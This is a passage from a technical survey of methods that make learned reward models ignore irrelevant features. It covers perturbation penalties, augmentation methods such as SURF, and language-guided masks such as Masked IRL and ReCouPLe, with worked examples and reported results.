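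5. Remove inputs that could not affect anyone's judgement in any context. Do not decide by their correlation with the labels.
6. If the reward has to work under new dynamics, remove the action and check that no memory or velocity reveals it. If large actions are costly, subtract a hand-written penalty for them instead of learning one.
7. After each change, test the reward on cases that break the suspected correlation, such as visits to the door from the left without the key. If a new variable improves ordinary held-out accuracy but makes these results worse, the model is probably using it as a distractor.

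Some inputs are both necessary and misleading. A camera image, for example, shows both the cube's size and its colour, and the designer cannot delete one without the other. The designer therefore has to keep the input and train the model to recognise which changes in it to ignore.

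## Training on altered copies of the state

State perturbation uses copies of training states, in which only an irrelevant part differs, to teach a reward model what to ignore. There are two ways to use the copies. One is to add them to the training data with the original labels, so that a comparison of trajectories A and B also becomes a comparison of their copies. The other is to penalise differences in score between a state and its copies:

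$$L = L_{\text{pref}} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(r(s) - r(\tilde{s}_i)\big)^2$$

Here $L_{\text{pref}}$ is the ordinary loss on the comparisons, $\tilde{s}_1, \dots, \tilde{s}_k$ are the copies of state $s$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty needs no labels, so it can also use states that nobody has compared.

### The two cubes with a penalty

In the two-cube example, training ended with weights of 2 on both size and colour, so the right choice had a probability of 0.5 once the colours were swapped.

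Suppose the designer makes copies of each cube in which only the colour changes, by one unit. Each copy's score differs from the original's by $w_{\text{colour}}$, so the penalty is $\lambda w_{\text{colour}}^2$. Size predicts the label just as well as colour on the training pairs, so shifting weight from colour to size reduces the penalty without losing accuracy. With $\lambda = 1$, training to the same probability of 0.982 on ordinary pairs gives weights of about 3.99 for size and 0.01 for colour. On swapped pairs, the probability of the right choice rises from 0.5 to 0.982.

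If the designer alters size by mistake, the same calculation gives (0, 4), and the model assigns a probability of only 0.018 to the right choice on a swapped pair. Held-out comparisons from the same source would not reveal the mistake, because both models assign a probability of 0.982 to the right choice on ordinary pairs. The mistake is easier to notice when the correlation is imperfect. If one training pair in ten has swapped colours and every label is correct, a model that has to ignore size cannot get its average loss below 0.33, while one that has to ignore colour can get it close to zero, so it is worth checking whether the penalty makes the model fit the labels worse.

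A penalty can also cover too many features. If it applies to both size and colour with $\lambda = 1$, the weights settle at about 0.2 each, and the model assigns a probability of only 0.60 to the right choice on its training pairs. As $\lambda$ grows, the reward approaches a constant, which gives a policy nothing to learn from.

### Adding copies or adding a penalty

Adding altered copies to the data can also stop the model from using colour in the cube example. If each pair has one copy with the colours swapped and the label kept, the gradients for colour cancel and training reaches weights of (4, 0). But the result depends on how many copies there are and how they differ from the originals. With only one swapped copy for every nine originals, training ends at the earlier weights of 2.87 and 1.13. Copies that make both cubes redder by the same amount don't change what this model learns,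 because the difference between the two scores stays the same. The penalty would still discourage the use of colour with these copies, because it compares each copy with its own original.

Yang, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficiency of Data Augmentation Consistency Regularization*, compared invariance constraints with training on altered copies outside reward learning. They proved that in linear regression, an exact invariance constraint has the same effect as removing the altered directions from the problem. For example, a problem might have 30 input variables, 50 training examples and a noise variance of 1, with copies that vary 25 irrelevant variables. The expected excess error is then 0.1 with the constraint and between 0.1 and 0.6 with added copies, depending on the alterations.

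They also trained image classifiers on 10,000 photographs from 100 classes. Adding seven altered copies of each photograph raised accuracy from 62.8% to 69.4%. With seven copies, the penalty gave 70.6% at a weight of 5 but 68.7% at a weight of 20, so it did better than added copies only with a suitable weight. Its advantage was larger with one copy per photograph (70.1% against 67.9%).

Work on policies gives similar results. In *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a method that penalises differences in the policy and its value estimates between original and altered states outperformed RAD, which only adds altered copies. In *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Guan, Verma and colleagues trained agents to play video games using the game's reward and a trainer's judgements of individual actions. The trainer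 also marked the relevant objects on the screen. Each approach alone clearly improved learning, and combining them worked best. These experiments concern classifiers and policies, so they are only indirect evidence about reward models.

### Cropping trajectories in time

An altered copy can also change where a clip starts and ends, without changing how any state looks. In *SURF*, Park, Seo and colleagues (2022) introduced what they describe as the first data augmentation designed specifically for learning rewards. It cuts a shorter piece from each of the two clips an annotator compared and keeps the label. The two pieces have the same length but can start at different points. This assumes that someone who prefers one clip will usually also prefer a slightly shifted or shortened version of it.

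SURF also labels pairs automatically when the reward model's confidence about which clip is better exceeds a threshold of 0.99 or 0.999, depending on the task. Park and colleagues added both techniques to PEBBLE, which first trains the policy to visit varied states and then learns a reward from comparisons. PEBBLE recalculates the rewards of all its stored experience whenever the reward model changes.

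In a task where a robot arm opens a window, SURF needed 400 comparisons to match a policy trained on the true reward, while PEBBLE alone needed about 2,500. SURF also improved on PEBBLE when both learned from camera images, and in one walking task it needed only 200 comparisons to come close to the performance of a policy trained on the true reward. All the labels came from a simulated annotator that applied the true reward without errors.

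These results show that cropping reduces the number of labels needed, but not that it removes spurious correlations. A red cube is red in every crop, so a reward model that relies on colour can continue to do so. The automatic labels cannot correct this, because the same model produces them.

Park and colleagues also compared cropping with two ways of altering the state itself, using 100 comparisons in a walking task. Multiplying the state by a random number between 0.8 and 1.2 improved on PEBBLE, though less than cropping did. Adding noise from a standard normal distribution to every input made learning worse. *Masked IRL* adds such noise only to irrelevant inputs.

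### Blurring the parts of an image that do not change

In *A State Augmentation based approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Verma and Kambhampati (2023) train an image-based reward model using both added copies and a penalty. They determine which pixels matter without asking anyone.

1. Compare each image in a trajectory with the previous one. The mask $M$ is 1 for each pixel that changed and 0 for the rest. The idea is that the changed pixels show the content that matters for the task.
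2. Use the mask to blur part of each image with a Gaussian filter. Repeat this at several strengths to get several altered copies of the whole trajectory.
3. Score every image in the original and in each copy. The invariance loss is the length of the vector of score differences, averaged over the copies:

$$L_I(\tau) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{G}} \big\lVert \mathbf{r}(\tau) - \mathbf{r}(\tilde{\tau}_i)\big\rVert_2$$

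4. Add the copies to the comparison data with the original labels, and minimise $L_{\text{pref}} + 0.6\,L_I$.

In the formula, $\mathbf{r}(\tau)$ lists the rewards of all the states in the trajectory and $\mathcal{G}$ is the set of blur strengths.

They added this to PEBBLE and compared it with PEBBLE alone on three simulated tasks. In Mountain Car, a car has to build up momentum to get out of a valley. In Quadruped-Walk, a four-legged robot has to walk, and in Sweep-Into, a robot arm has to sweep a puck to a goal. The first two tasks used 1,000 labels each and Sweep-Into used 10,000, all from a simulated annotator. In the learning curves, the combined method has a higher true return than PEBBLE alone on all three tasks, with the largest advantage early in training.

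However, it is unclear which pixels the method blurred. Verma and Kambhampati write that they perturb the unimportant pixels, but their formula does the opposite. With a missing bracket restored, it is

$$\tilde{I} = I \odot (1 - M) + G(I) \odot M,$$

where $G(I)$ is the blurred image and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Where $M = 1$, the copy takes the blurred pixel, so the formula blurs the parts that changed. To blur the rest, $M$ and $1-M$ would have to trade places.

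The error probably came from reusing an older formula. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) used it to blur one spot at a time, with a mask that marked the spot to blur. Guan and colleagues kept the formula but made the mask mark the relevant objects, although they describe blurring everything else and show an example of it. Verma and Kambhampati cite both papers. The mistake may therefore be only in the printed formula, but the learning curves can't confirm this because either version might speed up learning.

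Even with the formula corrected, the mask uses movement to identify what is relevant. It would blur the goal in Sweep-Into, which is relevant but does not move. In Chen and colleagues' example of the agent with a glass of water, it would keep the irrelevant ripples sharp because they move.

Blur is also a poor way to remove a dependence on colour. It softens edges and fine detail but hardly changes large areas of a single colour, such as a plain background. A reward model could rely entirely on the background's colour and incur almost no penalty.

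Verma and Kambhampati's experiments do not test whether the learned reward is any less sensitive to irrelevant features, because none of them changes the background or any other irrelevant feature after training. PEBBLE is the only baseline, and no experiment separates the effect of the penalty from that of the added copies. Comparing the method with a version that blurred the whole image would have shown whether the mask helped. In Guan and colleagues' experiments, untargeted blurring and random cropping did not help and sometimes made learning worse, but their masks came from people or from hand-written rules about each game. Verma and Kambhampati call their study preliminary, and it provides evidence only that the combined method learns faster than PEBBLE on these tasks.

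### Changing the camera and the lighting

The missing test is fairly easy to run. In *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed the camera angle or lighting in videos of successful robot behaviour and measured how much the scores of four video-based reward models moved. They also shuffled the frames, which destroys the order of the task and should lower the score. The table gives their results for simulated tasks.

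| Reward model | Change when nearby frames are shuffled | Size of change under heavy lighting changes | Size of change when the camera turns by 8° |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiTaR | −22.2% | 19.4% | 28.3% |
| VIPER | −10.2% | 49.7% | 40.9% |
| Diffusion Reward | −0.6% | 39.3% | 44.7% |
| ReWiND | +0.1% | 30.1% | 55.0% |

Shuffling the frames hardly changed the scores from Diffusion Reward and ReWiND, but altering the lighting or the camera changed them a great deal. DiTaR, Li and colleagues' own method, did best on all three measures. Even so, turning the camera by 8° changed its score more than shuffling the frames did. On real videos, though, its score changed by only 1.6% under heavy lighting changes and 4.3% when the camera turned, while the other models' scores changed by 10% to 35%.

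DiTaR trains two networks instead of using altered copies. The first learns to store what it needs to reconstruct the later frames of a video when it is also given the task instruction. Because the instruction already describes the task, this network should mostly store other things, such as the lighting. The second network then has to supply the information that the instruction provided, and the reward uses only its output. This avoids having to choose alterations, but the method relies on the instruction to describe what matters for the task.

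### Keeping different states apart

The penalty cannot work alone when there are no labels, because a constant reward would minimise it. This problem comes up with vision-language reward models, which can score a task without any training on it. They turn an image and a written goal, such as "pole vertically upright on top of the cart", into two vectors. The reward is the cosine similarity of the vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. These rewards are often noisy, and small visual changes can alter them.

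Koussios, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning*, reduce this noise with a contrastive augmentation loss. For each image $o$, the designer provides copies $o^+$ that should get the same reward and contrasting images $o^-$ that should get a different one. The loss is

$$L_{\text{CAL}} = \beta\,\text{std}\big(r(o), r(o^+_1), \dots, r(o^+_p)\big) - (1-\beta)\,\text{std}\big(r(o), r(o^-_1), \dots, r(o^-_n)\big),$$

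where std is the standard deviation and $\beta = 0.5$ in the main experiments. The loss falls when the copies' scores move together and when the contrasting images' scores move apart.

For a cart that balances a pole, the copy is a mirror image and the contrasting image is the same scene upside down. Suppose the original scores 0.30, its mirror image 0.26 and the upside-down image 0.28. The standard deviation of two numbers is half their difference, so the loss is 0.5 × 0.02 − 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. A constant reward lowers the loss to 0, but scoring the original and its mirror image 0.30 and the upside-down image 0.10 lowers it to −0.05, so a constant reward is no longer the best solution.

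The formula does not specify which image should score higher. If the upside-down pole scored 0.30 and the other two images 0.10, the loss would also be −0.05. The method therefore depends on the original model ranking the images roughly correctly. Koussios and colleagues found that the method could not correct a model that was badly wrong about the task.

During policy training, they adjusted about 0.2% of the reward model's parameters with this loss. They measured the EPIC distance to the true reward on three tasks: balancing the pole, moving a robot arm to a target, and turning a cube in a robot hand.

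| Task | Copies with the same reward | Contrasting image | EPIC distance before | EPIC distance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Mirror image | Upside-down image | 0.431 | 0.278 |
| Reach | Eight rotations of up to 40° | Another moment in the episode | 0.344 | 0.313 |
| ReposeCube | Six rotations of up to 30° | View from the opposite side | 0.296 | 0.261 |

The correlation with the true reward, calculated with the EPIC formula, rose from 0.63 to 0.85 in CartPole, but only from 0.76 to 0.80 in Reach and from 0.82 to 0.86 in ReposeCube. Policies also learned faster with the adjusted rewards.

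Raising or lowering $\beta$ made results worse, which suggests that both parts of the loss contribute, although this test used only two runs per setting. Koussios and colleagues also tried averaging the original model's scores over the copies, without further training. This did worse than training with the loss, so smoothing out noise doesn't fully explain the benefit.

The reward model was first trained on the true reward so that it could partly solve each task. It received no further true rewards while training with the contrastive loss, but most of the results show how well the loss improves a model that has already learned part of the task. In a separate experiment without this initial training, the policy learned to balance the pole only when the reward model used the contrastive loss.

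They also estimate that the loss replaces between 5,608 and 13,516 human comparisons, depending on the task. A well-designed preference study would probably need fewer comparisons. Theirs used pairs of consecutive images, which usually look almost the same, so each answer carries little information.

Other training objectives also guard against collapse. A Bradley-Terry loss helps to some extent, because a constant reward fits the labels badly. *HALO* (2025), a reward model for robot navigation, adds a term that encourages more distinct rewards for different actions.

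### Copies that do not look like real states

An alteration meant to change only an irrelevant feature can also introduce something new. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) reports that some agents mistook a blurred patch for their target when researchers blurred part of an image to test whether the agents relied on it. The researchers got better results by filling the patch from an average of many real frames.

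Guan and colleagues avoided covering regions with black squares for a similar reason. In one of their tasks, a taxi has to take a passenger to a destination, which is shown as a black square. Covering an irrelevant region in black would add a second destination to the image. A reward model trained to give this copy the same score as the original would learn to ignore destinations.

A simulator can avoid the problem by rendering the same state with a different camera or background. *Rewarding DINO* (2026), a reward model for robot images, randomises camera positions during training. The true reward comes from the positions of the robot and the objects, so it does not depend on the view.

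### Alterations that change the true reward

As the cubes show, penalising the wrong feature can do more harm than using no penalty. Real alterations are rarely that wrong, but strong ones often change something relevant. Yang and colleagues applied one to ten random transformations in a row to each photograph, with the penalty's weight fixed at 10. With one transformation, accuracy was 70.7% using the penalty and 68.6% using added copies. With ten, it was 69.0% using the penalty and 69.7% using added copies. They suggest that the penalty was forcing the model to make equal predictions for images whose correct labels had become different.

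Their theory also gives a reason to prefer a penalty when the alterations are slightly wrong, if its weight can be tuned. Copies with wrong labels bias a linear model, and more examples do not remove this bias. A penalty leaves the original labels unchanged, and its weight can shrink as the data grow. Tuning the weight requires test cases that show the harm, such as swapped pairs.

Some tasks have no suitable alteration. In Koussios and colleagues' version of Mountain Car, the reward depends on how far right the car is, and they found no two different states that should score the same. They instead used a loss that encourages the reward to change in proportion to the state. In Reach, they changed the task to make rotation safe, centring the camera's view on the arm's tip and no longer requiring the gripper to have a particular orientation. The same rotations could change the true reward in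 the original task, so a list of alterations from one project needs checking before it is used in another.

### Perturbations that are too narrow

The penalty constrains the model only over the range that the copies cover. In a linear model, this is enough, because a weight of zero on colour applies everywhere. A neural network can learn something like

$$r = 4 \cdot \text{size} + 3 \cdot \max(0,\ \text{colour} - 1).$$

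This reward ignores colour between 0 and 1, the range of the training cubes, so copies within that range incur no penalty. But it gives the warning lamp, which has size 0 and colour 3, a score of 6, higher than the large cube's 4. With copies limited to that range, the penalty neither causes the network to learn this reward nor prevents it, but adding copies with much stronger colours would prevent it.

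Zelezetsky, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Space Perturbations Improve Visual Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that methods that alter images assume the alterations cover the changes an agent will meet later. They instead add noise to a policy's internal representation of the image, along the directions in which it varies most during training. On four of five video games, this method handled unfamiliar visuals better than RAD, which alters images. The same method would be riskier for a reward model, because the directions of greatest variation can include relevant features, such as the position of the object a robot has to move.

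Training on variations of the right feature can also fail. *The Distracting Control Suite* (2021) tested policies with changing backgrounds, camera positions and colours. Training with these distractions improved performance when backgrounds or camera positions changed, but not when colours did. Performance on the training backgrounds also fell as their number increased, so greater variety made the task harder to learn.

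When a designer cannot list all the visual changes in advance, keeping appearance out of the reward's input may be better. In *Beyond Pixels*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) track points on the gripper and the relevant objects in 3D, and compute the reward from how these points move relative to each other. On a real robot, rewards learned from five demonstrations still worked without retraining after changes in position, camera view or object.

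A person or an object detector still has to choose which objects to track. In Guan and colleagues' study with human trainers, marking the relevant objects took little extra time. Software highlighted and followed the objects, and the trainers corrected its selection. In 30 minutes, the trainers gave an average of 2,026 judgements with markings, compared with 2,405 without.

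## Using language to say what matters

Choosing which parts of a state to alter, blur or track takes a designer's time, but people often say what matters anyway when they give an instruction or a reason for a choice. Two recent methods turn these statements into constraints on the reward model. Masked IRL uses an instruction to decide which inputs the model should ignore. ReCouPLe uses the reason for a choice to limit how the model may explain it.

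### From an instruction to a mask

In Masked IRL, a robot arm carries a mug, and the state consists of 19 numbers: three for the position of the robot's hand, nine for its rotation, three each for the positions of a person and a laptop, and one for the height of a table. Hwang and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4o a description of these numbers and an instruction, and asked it which ones the robot has to take into account. The answer is a mask $m$, with a 1 for each relevant number and a 0 for each irrelevant one. For "stay away from the laptop", the right mask has a 1 for each of the six numbers that give the positions of the hand and the laptop, and a 0 for the other 13.

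The reward model $r(s \mid \ell)$ also receives the instruction $\ell$, so one model can serve many preferences. Training minimises

$$L = L_{\text{IRL}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{s \in \tau} \sum_{j=1}^{19} (1 - m_j)\,\big| r(s^{(j)} \mid \ell) - r(s \mid \ell)\big|\right].$$

Here $L_{\text{IRL}}$ is the maximum-entropy loss on the demonstrations, and $s^{(j)}$ is a copy of the state with a random number between 0 and 1 added to input $j$. The factor $1 - m_j$ removes the penalty for relevant inputs. The instruction selects the features for this perturbation penalty, so the person's position can matter for "stay away from my face" and be irrelevant for "stay away from the laptop".

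This kind of mask cannot express everything a person might mean. It applies to the whole trajectory, so it cannot mark closeness to a stove as irrelevant only while the stove is off. It also cannot express that only the distance between the hand and the laptop matters. Both positions are relevant, so nothing trains the model to give the same score when the hand and the laptop move together.

### Masking compared with plain language input

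To compare ways of using the instruction, Hwang and colleagues simulated people who cared about up to five features: the mug's orientation and its distance from the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face. Each feature could be wanted, unwanted or irrelevant, which gives $3^5 - 1 = 242$ preferences. They trained on 40 of these and then fine-tuned on 30 new ones. They measured the win rate, which is how often the learned reward agreed with the true one about which of two unseen trajectories was better.

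The baseline, LC-RL, received the instruction as an input but had no mask. A second method used the mask to set irrelevant inputs to zero. Masked IRL had win rates up to 15% higher than those of earlier language-conditioned methods. LC-RL needed up to 4.7 times as much data to match Masked IRL, and the zeroing method needed up to 33% more data than Masked IRL.

How well zeroing worked depended heavily on the source of the mask. With perfect masks, computed from the true preference, both zeroing and the penalty beat LC-RL. With GPT-4o's masks, the penalty still beat LC-RL, but zeroing did poorly, especially when there were many demonstrations.

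The researchers then collected 1,200 demonstrations of 50 preferences on a real robot arm, which two experts guided by hand. They used each learned reward to pick the best trajectory from a test set. Compared with LC-RL, masking lowered regret by 59.4% with perfect masks and by 44.8% with GPT-4o's masks. The models had no further training for the new preferences.

These results show that masks help a reward model generalise from few demonstrations. They are weaker evidence about strong spurious correlations, because no test deliberately reversed one. The robot also chose from a fixed set of trajectories, so no policy searched for states where the learned reward was too high.

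### Why a penalty tolerates mistakes better than deletion

Suppose two paths differ only in their distance from a laptop, and a person picks the farther one 90% of the time. If the mask wrongly marks this distance as irrelevant and the model sets it to zero, the model gives each path a probability of 50%, no matter how many choices it is trained on.

With the penalty, the data can still push back. The added noise averages one half, so the average penalty is $\lambda w / 2$ if it counts once per choice. The total loss is lowest where

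$$\sigma(w) = 0.9 - \frac{\lambda}{2}.$$

At $\lambda = 0.2$, the model predicts the person's choice with a probability of 80% and still ranks the paths correctly. At $\lambda = 0.8$ or above, the weight is zero and the penalty has the same effect as deletion. The strength of the penalty therefore determines how much evidence the demonstrations need to overrule the mask. (Hwang and colleagues used $\lambda = 10$ in simulation and 1 on the real robot, but their losses have a different scale, so the values are not comparable with this example.)

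Another advantage of Masked IRL is that it uses masks only in training. Afterwards, the model receives the full state and the instruction. Zeroing, by contrast, needs a new mask for every new instruction, and a mistake in that mask removes information from the input. Sharing one network across many preferences probably helps too, since correct masks for similar instructions can offset a wrong one.

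Dropping a relevant variable from a mask does more harm than keeping an irrelevant one. If the mask keeps an irrelevant variable, the model is no better protected against relying on it than an ordinary reward model, but no worse either, and more varied demonstrations can correct that reliance. If the mask drops a relevant variable, training works against the true reward, and with zeroing, more demonstrations cannot repair this.

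Even the penalty offers little protection when the data contain a substitute for a variable the mask drops. If the person always sits behind the laptop, and the mask drops the laptop's position but keeps the person's, the model can explain every demonstration by distance from the person. Shifting the weight to that distance removes the penalty without worsening the fit, just as penalising size did in the cube example. A language model that writes masks should therefore keep a variable when it is unclear whether the variable matters.

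### Vague instructions

GPT-4o's masks did lean in this direction. Hwang and colleagues measured the masks' precision and recall for six simple preferences, each about being near to or far from one object. Precision is the share of variables marked relevant that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant variables that the mask keeps. The vague instructions left out either the object ("Stay away") or the relation ("Table").

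| Instruction | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.789 | 1.000 |
| Vague | 0.531 | 0.910 |
| Vague, then clarified by a language model | 0.705 | 0.882 |

With clear instructions, the masks kept every relevant variable, but about a fifth of the variables they kept were irrelevant. The masks in the main comparison had to cover up to five features, including the mug's orientation, so they probably dropped some relevant variables. That would explain why zeroing did so badly there.

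To clarify a vague instruction, the researchers gave GPT-5 the instruction, the demonstration and the shortest path between the same two points. If the demonstrated path rises higher above the table than the shortest path, "Stay away" probably means "Stay away from the table". GPT-5's output included the right instruction 76.4% of the time. On preferences the model had not seen in training, Masked IRL with clarified instructions had a win rate 21.4% higher than LC-RL with vague ones. This result slightly overstates the benefit, because the researchers trained on the most accurate of five rounds of clarification, and identifying that round requires knowing the right answers.

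Clarification raised precision a great deal, but recall fell from 0.910 to 0.882, a drop about as large as the measurement error. Still, a wrong clarification gives a mask that leaves out the object the person meant, whereas a vague instruction tends to give one that keeps too much.

The clarification also draws on the same ambiguous demonstrations. If the laptop and the person are on the same side of the table, a path that curves away from one also curves away from the other, and GPT-5 has to guess which one matters. A wrong guess is worse than added noise because the penalty then trains the reward to ignore the object that matters.

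People also leave out requirements that seem obvious, such as keeping the coffee upright. GPT-5 is prompted to keep the exact wording of the command and fill in what it refers to, so it is unlikely to add a requirement that isn't in the command. A mask for "stay away from the laptop" would then mark the mug's rotation as irrelevant, and the penalty would make the reward model less likely to learn that tilting the mug is bad, even if the mug stayed level in every demonstration. The experiments did not test this, because each clear instruction included everything the simulated person cared about. A designer can protect such requirements by always keeping certain variables in the mask.

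The researchers plan to add cameras to the system, according to MIT AeroAstro's *LLMs help robots understand vague instructions and focus on key details*. Cameras would make the masks harder to write because a pixel, unlike a position, does not belong to one object.

### Soft masks in other methods

*QuickLAP*, by Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), also avoids deletion, but puts the mask in a Bayesian prior. It learns from physical corrections, such as a driver nudging the steering wheel of a semi-autonomous car while saying "Stay away from the cones!" The reward is a weighted sum of hand-defined features. A language model produces a mask, a suggested change to each weight, and its confidence in that change. The prior lets the weights of masked features change only a little.

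For example, suppose a nudge takes the car one unit farther from both a cone and a puddle. If the prior variance is 1.01 for the cone's weight and 0.01 for the puddle's, and the language model's confidence about the size of the change is zero, the weights rise by 1.01 and 0.01. A hundred similar nudges would raise the puddle's weight by 1, so a mistaken mask slows learning but doesn't prevent it. Abi Nader and colleagues report that the method reduced the error in the learned reward by over 70% compared with using corrections alone or combining the two signals by simpler rules. Participants in their user studies also preferred the behaviour it learned.

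*TransMASK* (Parekh, Culbertson and Losey, 2026) learns a mask for a policy from demonstrations alone, without language. It multiplies the state by a matrix whose weights sum to 1 in each row, so more weight on one input leaves less for the others. It trains the matrix and the policy together to copy the demonstrated actions. Weight on an irrelevant input that only roughly tracks a relevant one makes the copying less accurate, so training tends to shift weight away from that input.

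In simulated tasks with distracting blocks, the matrix came to give more weight to the robot, the target block and the goal. When the lighting and the table changed, TransMASK's success was about 9% higher than the next best method's, but every method's success fell by at least 45%. Parekh and colleagues suggest that TransMASK's success fell because some of its inputs came from an image network that mixed relevant and irrelevant information.

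They also warn that small datasets can contain accidental correlations that make the mask wrong. When two inputs are perfectly correlated, language can supply the missing information about which one to drop.

### From a reason to a direction

An annotator who compares two clips can say what mattered by giving a reason, such as "because the cube is larger". ReCouPLe, which Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues introduced in 2026, uses this reason to restrict how the reward model can account for the choice.

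A trained network turns a trajectory $\tau$ into a vector $\phi(\tau)$. A frozen language model turns the task description, such as "pick up the larger cube", into a vector $\theta$, and the reason into a vector $\psi$. The reward is $r(\tau) = \phi(\tau) \cdot \theta$. ReCouPLe splits the trajectory's vector into a part along the reason and a part at right angles to it:

$$\phi_\parallel(\tau) = \frac{\phi(\tau) \cdot \psi}{\lVert \psi \rVert^2}\, \psi, \qquad \phi_\perp(\tau) = \phi(\tau) - \phi_\parallel(\tau).$$

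The reward splits in the same way, into $r_\parallel = \phi_\parallel \cdot \theta$ and $r_\perp = \phi_\perp \cdot \theta$. For a pair in which the annotator prefers A to B, let $\Delta_\parallel$ and $\Delta_\perp$ be the differences between A and B in each part. The first loss is the Bradley-Terry loss applied only to the part along the reason:

$$L_{\text{reason}} = -\log \sigma(\Delta_\parallel).$$

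This loss alone would leave the model free to use other features as well. ReCouPLe therefore adds a consistency loss, which comes in two versions:

$$L_{\text{EC}} = \Delta_\perp^2, \qquad L_{\text{IC}} = -\log \sigma(\Delta_\parallel - \Delta_\perp) - \log \sigma(\Delta_\parallel + \Delta_\perp).$$

The equality version (EC) requires the two trajectories to have the same reward apart from the stated reason. The inequality version (IC) is looser. Its first term encourages the stated reason to account for more of the preference than everything else does, and its second is the ordinary loss on the total reward. A final term,

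$$L_{\text{ratio}} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{|r_\parallel|}{|r_\parallel| + |r_\perp| + \epsilon} - \alpha\right),$$

penalises the model if more than a share $\alpha$ of the reward lies along the reason. Here $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

For example, let $\psi = (1, 0)$ and $\theta = (1, 1)$, and suppose the network gives the preferred trajectory the vector (2, 2) and the other one (0, 0). The rewards are 4 and 0, but half the difference lies outside the reason, so the equality loss is 4. If the vectors become (4, 3) and (0, 3), the difference in reward is still 4, but all of it lies along the reason. Both trajectories also get a reward of 3 from outside the reason, which can represent parts of the task that the reason doesn't cover.

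The first loss can teach the model only if the reason and the task description have related embeddings. If $\psi$ and $\theta$ are at right angles, $r_\parallel$ is zero for every trajectory. In the cube experiments, the task descriptions already included the words "larger cube", which probably made this condition easier to meet.

### Swapped colours and backgrounds

The main test used the four cube tasks described earlier, with the colours swapped after training. ReCouPLe with the equality loss, trained on picking and placing together, reached 0.820 accuracy on picking pairs with swapped colours. An ordinary model trained only on picking reached 0.540. Part of the gain came from training on two tasks, since a model trained on both without reasons reached 0.600.

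The next table shows accuracy on swapped pairs when all four tasks shared one model.

| Task | Vectors, no reasons | Vectors, ReCouPLe-EC | Images, no reasons | Images, ReCouPLe-EC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick | 0.707 | 0.773 | 0.533 | 0.960 |
| Push | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.867 | 1.000 |
| Place | 0.840 | 0.880 | 0.833 | 1.000 |
| Pull | 0.907 | 0.860 | 0.587 | 0.980 |

The gains were much larger with images than with vectors, but the two results are not directly comparable because the image clips were 64 steps long and the vector clips were only four.

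ReCouPLe-EC lost only on pulling with vectors, where it scored 0.860, compared with 0.907 without reasons and 0.913 for RFP, a baseline that learns to predict the stated reason's score as an extra task. RFP's lead may be partly luck, because its accuracy on pulling was only 0.700 with the original colours, even though that test is easier. All figures are averages of three runs.

In the earlier test with swapped background colours, ReCouPLe-IC raised accuracy from 0.233 to 0.793 on a pushing task and from 0.113 to 0.900 on a version with a wall. The equality version scored lower, at 0.713 and 0.760, probably because annotators in this test gave various reasons and the clips in a pair also differed in ways that the stated reason did not cover.

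The reasons also helped on a task with no training comparisons. After training on two pushing tasks and one in which a robot carries a puck past a wall, the models were tested on the carrying task without the wall. Accuracy was 0.663 with ReCouPLe-EC and 0.547 without reasons.

### How the reasons help

Removing the consistency loss lowered average accuracy on swapped pairs from 0.872 to 0.726 in the two-task experiment. Without reasons, the average was 0.710, the same as RFP's. Telling the model the reason therefore did almost nothing by itself, and nearly all of the benefit came from penalising other explanations of the choice. The ratio term's effect is less clear, because the researchers removed it only after removing the consistency loss, and by then it made little difference.

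However, these losses do not link the word "larger" to size. The trajectory network starts untrained, so if every large cube were red, it could place redness along the direction for "the cube is larger" and still satisfy every loss. The choice of tasks probably prevents this. The larger cube was red in picking and pulling but blue in placing and pushing, and every jointly trained group included both kinds of task, so size can explain "the cube is larger" in all of them and redness cannot. The background colours were also reversed between the two pushing tasks.

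The models trained without reasons were trained on the same reversals but benefited less, so the shared reason did contribute. This is possibly because a model without reasons can learn "red is good for picking, blue is good for placing", and a direction shared between tasks makes that harder to learn. The experiments do not show that reasons would help if the spurious correlation were the same in every task. A useful control would replace every reason with the same meaningless sentence. If accuracy stayed high, the benefit would come from sharing a direction, and the meaning of the words would matter little.

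The exact wording was not critical. When the researchers replaced the single reason with 16 paraphrases per task, such as "object is larger" or "smaller cube is not picked", accuracy on swapped picking pairs rose from 0.820 to 0.867.

ReCouPLe also works when most comparisons come without a reason. When only a quarter of the pairs had reasons and the rest used the ordinary loss, accuracy was 0.783 on swapped picking pairs and stayed at 0.940 for placing. Increasing the number of comparisons per task from 200 to 2,000 raised ReCouPLe-EC's accuracy for picking from 0.733 to 0.913, while the model without reasons improved only from 0.573 to 0.693.

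### Reasons from real people

All of these reasons were synthetic. In the cube tasks, the reason was always that the cube was larger, which was always true. In the background and transfer tasks, the researchers calculated how much each part of the true reward favoured the preferred clip, then chose a reason at random, with parts that contributed more being more likely to be chosen. The reasons therefore varied somewhat, but they did not simulate an annotator who regularly cites the wrong thing.

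In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026), annotators compared 350 pairs of simulated off-road drives and ticked reasons for their choices, such as "safe clearance" or "smoothness". The researchers trained a reward model to predict both the choices and the reasons. They also tried a regulariser that uses no reasons and penalises large rewards and sudden changes in reward between steps. They then trained policies on the task's own reward plus the learned reward, which had a weight of 0.1 or 0.2. Three people compared the resulting policies without knowing which was which.

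| Reward model trained on | Success, weight 0.1 | Success, weight 0.2 | Preferred by judges, weight 0.1 | Preferred by judges, weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 66.7% | 65.0% | 33.1% | 23.1% |
| Choices and reasons | 73.3% | 68.3% | 65.4% | 66.6% |
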